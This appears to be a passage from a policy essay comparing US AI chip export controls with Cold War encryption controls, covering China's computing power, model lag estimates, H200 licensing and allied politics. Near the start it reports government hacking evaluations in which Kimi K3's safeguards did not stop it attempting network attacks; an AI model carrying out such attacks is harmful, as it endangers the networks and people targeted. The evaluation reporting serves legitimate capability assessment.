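General tests can hide larger gaps in particular skills. British and American government institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on hacking tasks in July 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski report:

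| Task | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code they chose through flaws in a browser component (41 flaws) | None | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attacks on that network completed, out of ten | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off some safeguards on the closed models to measure the models' full ability, so ordinary customers would get less of that ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

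The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that people exaggerate the commercial threat from open-weight models. The leading companies also keep making each level of ability cheaper, he says, so customers have less reason to switch. That may be right about most customers, but a criminal might accept a weaker or more expensive model if nobody can see what he asks it or cut him off.

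### A fixed level and a relative lead

A cipher only has to be strong enough to resist attack. Encryption reached what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, and so did anyone who downloaded a sound program with a 128-bit key.

A lead in AI is relative. Companies competing for customers, or armies using AI to plan against each other, care about whose model is better at the time. A Chinese developer that in 2029 matches the best American model of 2026 has something useful, but is still behind if American models have improved since. Efficiency gains alone therefore don't defeat a policy of preserving the American lead, because they also help the country with more chips. A follower could erase that lead only with better methods than the leader has, or in an area of work where further improvement stops mattering.

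Some dangers depend instead on a fixed level of capability. A model good enough to help someone make a dangerous virus doesn't become harmless when a better model appears. For these dangers, chip controls can only delay others from reaching that level, by roughly the number of years in the formula, and publishing the weights of one capable model ends the delay at once. Officials faced the same problem with PGP, because its users needed only one good copy and had no reason to care whether the NSA had something better.

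Kimi K3's results illustrate both cases. A model that completes one attack in ten is well behind one that completes six or seven in ten in a contest between attackers. But one in ten may be too many for a company with a weakly defended network, because an attacker can run the model again.

Some dangerous models may never have needed many chips. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train. One H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second could do that in about three days. They worry that similar tools could help design biological weapons. No plausible limit on chip exports would keep so little compute from a foreign laboratory.

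Officials also can't rely for long on training compute to identify dangerous models. Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover many ordinary models from smaller firms, much as the old limits on supercomputers came to cover desktop computers. Meanwhile, better methods let a developer reach the same ability without crossing the threshold. Ball notes that some thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, because those models' gains came after pre-training.

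The value of a delay depends on how people use it. The first developer to build a model with dangerous capabilities can use it to find and fix weaknesses before others can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues think this could work for software, where a stronger model may find a flaw before a weaker one does. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

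## Commercial and allied pressure to relax controls

A government can also withdraw a control that still works, under pressure from exporters, legislators or allies who find it too burdensome. Several of these pressures helped end the encryption controls, and most have a counterpart in the politics of AI chips.

### Foreign sales

Diffie and Landau point out that American companies lost little by giving up exports in 1950, because they had few foreign customers. By the 1990s most of their potential customers were abroad. Encryption was a small part of most products, but a buyer who thought it too weak might buy the whole system from a European or Asian competitor. Even after the government freed 56-bit encryption for export in 1998, customers wanted 128-bit keys, which seemed to cost no more.

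Nvidia makes a similar case for selling to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips keep writing software for them, while those who can't will help Huawei improve. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), used much the same argument to justify looser rules for the H200 in January 2026, saying in a BIS press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

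But Nvidia loses less from a refused sale than a software company did. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so a blocked export was lost income. Nvidia can make only a limited number of chips, because factories, packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). It can sell other customers most of the chips China doesn't buy. Its share price rose more than 1,300% between November 2022, a month after the first controls, and October 2026, though it has fallen sharply since. If supply catches up with demand, losing China will hurt Nvidia more.

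### Congress and the public

In 1996 members of Congress began introducing bills to limit the executive's power over encryption exports. Later versions were called Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE). None had enough votes to override the Clinton administration's promised veto, but support grew. By September 1999 a SAFE bill had passed all five committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to the House floor. The administration then announced it would loosen the rules itself, which gave the industry much of what it wanted while leaving officials free to change the rules again. Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley.

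Congress now wants to limit the executive's discretion over chips too, but to tighten the controls. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill along with the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, Faisal reports. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the White House to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions. In the 1990s encryption dispute, industry had instead sought Congress's help against the president.

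Encryption exporters had supporters whom Nvidia lacks. Ordinary people used encryption, civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned for it, and Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit raised the possibility that courts would strike down controls on source code as censorship. A comparable free-speech claim for shipping an H200 seems hard to make, and most Americans don't obviously benefit when Alibaba buys one. Some independent analysts, such as James Lewis, think the chip controls backfire, but the main defenders of chip sales are chipmakers and the officials they have persuaded.

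This left Nvidia vulnerable in November 2026, when Huang briefly resigned over allegations about his private life, including a relationship with the former head of Megaspeed. Calls for tougher rules quickly followed. At the Senate hearing on December 3, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, presented the issue as a rare point of agreement between the parties. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said the only people who seemed to disagree were those who stood to make money, according to Hendrix's transcript.

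### The government's own interests

The encryption controls also made it harder for the armed forces to buy commercial software with strong encryption. Diffie and Landau think loosening the controls was the only practical way to get manufacturers to include it.

Chip controls do not have this side effect, because Nvidia could make a weaker chip for China without weakening the ones it sold at home. But the US government has gained a financial interest in exports. It was to receive 15% of the proceeds from H20 sales, and it takes 25% on the H200. At 25%, the $2.4 billion in licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026 would have brought in about $600 million. That is a tiny part of the federal budget, but it weakens the claim that officials judge each licence on security alone.

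### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 shows how quickly a government can drop a control that burdens friendly countries. The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. All other countries faced caps, normally 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Governments and companies that accepted security conditions could get more.

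The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep most of the world's AI computing in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia objected to it. The European Commission also objected, because the rule capped sales to some EU members, such as Poland and Portugal, but not to others. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

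The rule had barely begun, so nobody had found a way round it. BIS has since revived part of the idea by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Washington stopped sales of the weakened H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again by August. According to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls, it reportedly did so in exchange for China relaxing its own controls on critical minerals. As part of the reversal, Washington also let sales of chip-design software resume.

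In October 2025 President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. In December, after months of lobbying by Huang, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 on these terms:

- Performance: A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, well under that limit.
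- Volume: Sales of each product to China can't exceed half its American volume, and production can't take factory capacity away from American customers, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.
- Buyers: The Chinese purchaser must have export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.
- Testing: An independent laboratory in the United States must check each product's performance and security.
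- Route: The easier review covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government charges a 25% duty on them.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed how BIS had used this discretion. Reuters reporting, carried in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), gives an idea of what happened to the chips:

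| Stage | Nvidia and AMD chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
| Delivered | About 10,000 H200s each to several large internet companies |

If all the approved chips were H200s, they would match the computing power of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

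The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Sales of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would mean a price of $4,000 each, which is implausibly low. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters or the reported stock is overstated.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She did not say why, or whether shipments would resume. The January rule remained in force as of December 5, so companies could still apply for licences.

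### China's countermeasures

China's government has also held up many of the sales that Washington allowed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. When Washington eased the H200 rules, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

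By August, China was approving H200 imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each large company's American licences are thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Keeping them offshore could give Chinese companies extra compute while reserving the home market for Huawei.

This partly supports Nvidia's argument, because the Chinese government evidently also believes that buying American chips creates dependence. But it means Washington can't create that dependence just by allowing sales. No foreign government in the 1990s had a comparable reason to reject American encryption, since users could replace one program with another fairly easily.

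China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. That October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths. The American foreign direct product rule similarly covers foreign-made chips. China suspended the wider controls after Trump and Xi met.

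If the reported exchange over the H20 is accurate, China has already used minerals to get a chip control lifted. *The Cold War History of Export Controls* (Galeev and Sastry) points out that the Soviet Union had no such leverage. American officials could reduce China's leverage by developing other suppliers, but mines and refineries take years to build.

### Europe after Echelon, and the allies today

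In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only up to 64 bits. Each member could still decide how to treat stronger encryption. In April 1999 a report for the European Parliament drew attention to Echelon, an interception network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Many Europeans concluded that it spied on their companies. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, acknowledged that this was part of its purpose, though the US government said it did not pass secrets to American firms.

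European governments had disagreed about encryption. Denmark had no controls, while France restricted its use even at home. Diffie and Landau say Echelon united these governments in wanting protection from American interception. In June 2000 the EU ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners. On July 17 the Clinton administration dropped licence requirements for exports to the EU and several other countries. The EU's decision explains why Washington, having issued new rules in January 2000, loosened them again within six months, though it came too late to explain the January rules themselves.

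No scandal has given today's allies a similar security reason to abandon chip controls. Their objections are mostly commercial, and each has something different at stake:

| | What it supplies | What it could lose | Reason to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | About a fifth of ASML's sales | ASML needs American parts |
| Japan | Etching, deposition and other tools | A major export to China | Worry about China's military |
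| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Chinese customers, and access to tools for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China | Dependence on American defence |
| Taiwan | Most advanced AI chips | Chinese orders, though TSMC's best lines are full | Threat of a Chinese attack |

Taiwan probably has the most reason to cooperate and the Netherlands the least, which is awkward because only the Netherlands can supply EUV machines.

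### Did CoCom hold together?

CoCom restricted trade with the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 without a binding treaty. Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Lind and Mastanduno are more pessimistic and draw three lessons for the chip controls.

Lind and Mastanduno's first lesson is that controls grow. CoCom's list began with a narrow set of military technology. It expanded because civilian industry also supported the Soviet army, because presidents used controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and because politicians feared looking weak. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives allies more reason to cheat. The chip controls have also grown almost every year, and a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that he had fought "every day" to limit them.

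They also argue that some technology will get past the controls, and that China will make better use of it than the Soviet Union did. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were stealing foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. But Soviet factories struggled to use what they got. One group of managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the operator should use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing and improving technology.

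The third lesson is that controls cause quarrels among allies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. The United States responded with sanctions on both companies, including a ban on importing Toshiba products.

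The two accounts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lind and Mastanduno say CoCom clearly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from remaining a military rival, but that it plausibly helped the West keep its technological lead. One Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. Since chip controls are also meant to preserve a lead, the second standard is the fairer one. Galeev and Sastry agree that much of CoCom's success was due to Soviet disorganisation. A truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic committee might all compete for the same smuggled IBM computer. They also warn that conditions were more favourable for CoCom than they are for chip controls. Trade is now far more interconnected, allies' economic interests conflict more, and China is deeply involved in chip supply chains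 and has recruited specialists from companies like ASML and TSMC.

The Toshiba case suggests that allied cooperation is more likely to fail for tools that several countries make, such as etching tools, than for EUV machines. CoCom's discipline also weakened when Washington asked for exceptions for its own companies, because other members then asked for more too. The H200 licences could have the same effect. If Washington asks the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing machines in China, a Dutch minister can reply that the United States approved 879,000 AI chips for Chinese companies in six months.

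## What chip controls have achieved so far

Few of the H200s that the United States licensed in 2026 have reached mainland China, so the licences have not yet changed much. Whether the controls as a whole have worked depends on the measure. A country short of chips can still have excellent models, but its companies may not have enough chips to serve everyone who wants to use them.

### How much computing power China has

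ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies have obtained from every source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese designers, mainly Huawei | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
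| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Rental is the least certain item, because cloud companies don't disclose their customers. ChinaTalk estimated the size of known projects, such as ByteDance's in Malaysia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones.

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, separately estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude. A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply without the rented chips.

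Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary from 5% to 14%, mostly because researchers count different chips. The shares in the table are ChinaTalk's figures divided by Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Similar published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% | Just over 5% |
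| The same, plus smuggled chips and those of other Chinese designers | 1.82 million | 9% | About 10% |
| The same, plus rented chips | 2.84 million | 14% | More than an eighth |

The 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts the chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled and rented chips. The 10% comes from customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the American share since 2022 at 72%. By that measure, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than all Chinese companies combined have access to.

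By the American Action Forum's count, the American share is much larger, with US firms accounting for 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. But this counts chips by the company that designed them, regardless of where they ended up.

Chinese companies' share of AI computing power has fallen over time. They have to keep adding chips quickly just to hold their share, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

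China also depends on foreign factories more than these totals suggest. Huawei used shell companies to get about 2 million dies from TSMC, according to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 of its 910Cs, with two. Those chips needed 1.9 million dies in total, so TSMC could have made nearly all of them.

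### How good Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the developer published the weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so by December 3 it was 93 days.

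Other measurements put Chinese models further behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index.

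Assessments of Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, differed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Raschka put the model's lag at 95 days, while Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at no less than four months and probably six.

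Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, or accidentally train it on the questions, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. Kimi K3 also did much worse at hacking than its general scores suggest.

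Raschka's comparison leaves out closed Chinese models, which could make China look further behind than it is. The most important of these is Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched in November 2026 without publishing its weights. Alibaba says it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Bloomberg reported. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies use internally before release, which could make China's lag look smaller than it is.

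Some widely quoted figures give the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October.

Such percentages can be nearly meaningless. The Next Web (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that the best American model led the best Chinese one by less than three percentage points in March. The scores were 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and the 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower score. But only differences matter on a scale of this kind, since adding 1,000 points to every model would change no prediction and would shrink the percentage. On the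 usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time:

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>) ≈ 0.56

A lag in months is easier to interpret, but the amount of progress made in a month also varies. Mowshowitz remarks that "the months are denser now". If American models are improving faster than they were in 2024, a three-month lag may mean a bigger difference in ability today than it did then.

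### How widely China can use its models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within four days it had stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the compute to serve them, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

The same thing happened in a milder form with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes customers on a 199-yuan monthly plan who nearly reached their limit after a few complex tasks. One developer ran 49 requests through two higher-priced accounts and calculated that the old plan had offered 1.94 times as much use as the new one. The test was small, but Moonshot had already turned away business customers in 2024, saying it did not have enough computing power.

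Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi in February 2025 that he was less worried than before about making advanced chips in China, The Cipher Brief reports. But in September 2026 Huawei admitted that it could not meet demand for its AI chips.

Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that some older and weaker chips in China sit partly idle because software doesn't run well on them and their owners struggle to match them with customers. Including these chips in a national total of H100-equivalents therefore makes China look better supplied than it is.

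Rationing also doesn't prove that the controls caused the shortage, since demand for AI chips exceeds supply everywhere. Chinese AI use is still growing despite the rationing. Huxiu puts it at about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though low Chinese prices account for some of that difference.

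Publishing a model's weights partly offsets the chip shortage. A cloud company in California can run Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own Nvidia chips, so people outside China can use the model even if Moonshot has no capacity left. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told The Cipher Brief that 17 of the top 20 models on Hugging Face were Chinese. The shortage therefore limits Moonshot's income and its customers in China more than the spread of its models.

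### Why the effect of the controls is hard to isolate

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how many chips China would have without them. No other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison. American private investment in AI is 23 times China's, according to the Stanford figures, so Chinese companies would probably have bought far fewer chips than American ones even without the controls. Beijing has also discouraged purchases that Washington allowed, so its own policy caused part of the shortage.

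The controls also left large gaps for years. By ChinaTalk's count, about 86% of the computing power that China bought legally came from chips sold after October 2022, such as the H800 and H20. IFP points out that DeepSeek trained its leading models on American chips it could buy because restrictions came late, and that Huawei stockpiled dies and memory before the rules took effect. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is therefore little evidence of how a Chinese developer would do under strict controls. Huawei's stock of foreign memory was not due to run out until 2026, and the rule on renting chips abroad is a few weeks old.

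Distillation can hide a shortage of compute. A developer that distils an American model gets some of the benefit of American chips, so its model may stay only a few months behind no matter how few chips it owns. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why it is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks.

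The earlier formula for a follower implies that a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute should be roughly nine months behind, if compute and methods together improve results 12-fold a year in both countries (ln 7 / ln 12 = 0.78 years). CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to this. Raschka's estimate of two to three months is much shorter, which could mean that Chinese developers distil, use their chips better, or do better on tests than in practice. It could also mean that national totals are a poor guide to how much compute one leading company has.

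A developer's skill and priorities can outweigh its access to chips. On December 1, 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford and also makes its own, yet Ergo was 175 days behind the leading closed models on Raschka's measure, nearly three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release. Amazon may, however, have been aiming for a cheaper model rather than the best one.

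### The case that the controls are working

The best evidence that chip controls have limited China's computing power is that companies applied to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips there between December 2025 and May 2026. If most were H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, their combined computing power would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of what China had acquired from all sources up to then. Some applications may have been speculative, and Beijing might have blocked many of the purchases. Even so, Chinese companies would very likely have more compute now if Nvidia had been free to sell to them since 2022.

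The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. It also says that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. The second claim seems exaggerated. On Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei would need about 13 times its 2026 output to match half of Nvidia's output that year, or about 33 times if Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold in 2027. Both increases are far beyond anything Huawei has planned.

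Supporters also argue that a control can succeed by making AI more expensive for China. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that the controls impose "a large differential cost". Power use at Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of the size of that cost. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and supplies 170 megawatts to its equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A server of H100s, a chip from 2022, needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

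On this view, good Chinese models don't show that the controls have failed. Sanders expects China to remain a "fast follower" as long as the United States keeps its advantage in computing power. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, says that efficient methods can't replace large amounts of compute at the frontier. Both accept that China will probably build its own advanced chip industry eventually, and they value the controls for the time they provide before then.

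### The case that they are not

If the purpose was to secure an American lead in AI, a lag of only a few months after four years of controls is a poor result. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Then Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a test of designing web pages and other interfaces. On Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Washington relaxed some controls in that period, including those on the H200, so the shorter lag is imperfect evidence of how well strict controls work. Fedasiuk, who declared that China had caught up, also co-wrote *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*. The two positions are compatible, because a ban can keep China from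 making advanced chips without keeping it from making advanced models.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that policy relies too much on hardware, for three reasons:

- Demand for AI is growing so fast that smugglers and middlemen will always find it worth breaking the rules.
- Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and more efficient inference, so they adapt to a shortage of chips instead of being stopped by it.
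- Countries benefit from AI by putting it to use throughout the economy, and small models that need few advanced chips are often good enough for that.

It proposes controlling several layers at once. Governments would set thresholds on training compute, verify who uses leading models through the cloud, and restrict what people can ask a model to do and on what scale. A rival would find it harder to evade all of these controls than any single one. The plan would work only if allies adopted it together, and Chatham House complains that Washington's frequent policy changes make this difficult.

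Better algorithms do reduce the computing power AI needs, but they help American developers too. DeepSeek is also a weaker example than Chatham House suggests, since it trained on nearly full-speed Nvidia chips. The argument about deploying AI partly supports the controls, because a chip shortage is most apparent when millions of people want to use a model. The exception is small models, which no chip control will keep out of Chinese factories and offices.

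The proposed layers also have limits. Compute thresholds and checks on cloud customers still depend on knowing where the chips are. The United States adopted a version of the customer checks in November 2026. Restricting what people ask a model works only while its owner runs it, so nobody can enforce such restrictions on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public.

Evidence that Chinese chips are good enough to train leading models would hurt the policy more than smuggling does. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. But DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. If several companies do what Meituan says it did and produce good models, the American lead will depend only on the number and speed of chips.

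### What to look for in 2027

Neither side has committed itself to exact figures, but their arguments lead to different expectations:

| | If the controls are working | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of world AI computing power | Falls well below 10% | Holds steady or rises |
| Best Chinese open-weight model at release, on Raschka's measure | More than four months behind | Three months behind or less |
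| Moonshot's next major model | Late 2027 or after | By mid-2027 |
| Service in China | More quotas and suspended subscriptions | Rationing eases as Huawei delivers more chips |

The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage to get worse, because demand is growing faster than Huawei's output. But Huxiu cites a report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Together, the chips would have about as much computing power as the whole Horinger site.

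A wider gap in 2027 would still not show that chip controls caused it, because American companies are making distillation harder while Washington restricts renting, and either could slow Chinese developers. Comparing Chinese companies with one another may be more informative. Existing rental deals above the new limit need licences by February 17, 2027. This should hurt companies that depend on foreign data centres, as Moonshot apparently does, more than companies whose chips are in China. If Moonshot falls behind its Chinese rivals after that date, the rental rule is a likely reason.

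### Four years against forty

Diffie and Landau credited the encryption controls with forty years of success, but few civilians wanted encryption for most of that time. The chip controls are only four years old and have faced enormous demand for chips from the start. Four years into the Cold War controls on encryption, an observer could not have guessed how long they would last or what would end them.

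Like the controls on encryption, chip controls have so far done more to delay widespread use than to prevent access altogether. By the early 1990s, a determined foreigner could get strong encryption, but most people's everyday products did not include it. In 2026, a few Chinese companies can build models close to the American ones, but they struggle to serve all the people in China who want to use them. The NSA could accept some foreigners having strong encryption because it cared about the mass of ordinary traffic. American officials have less reason to be content with limiting how many people Chinese companies can serve, since some of the uses they worry about most, such as hacking and weapons research, need one good model and relatively few users.
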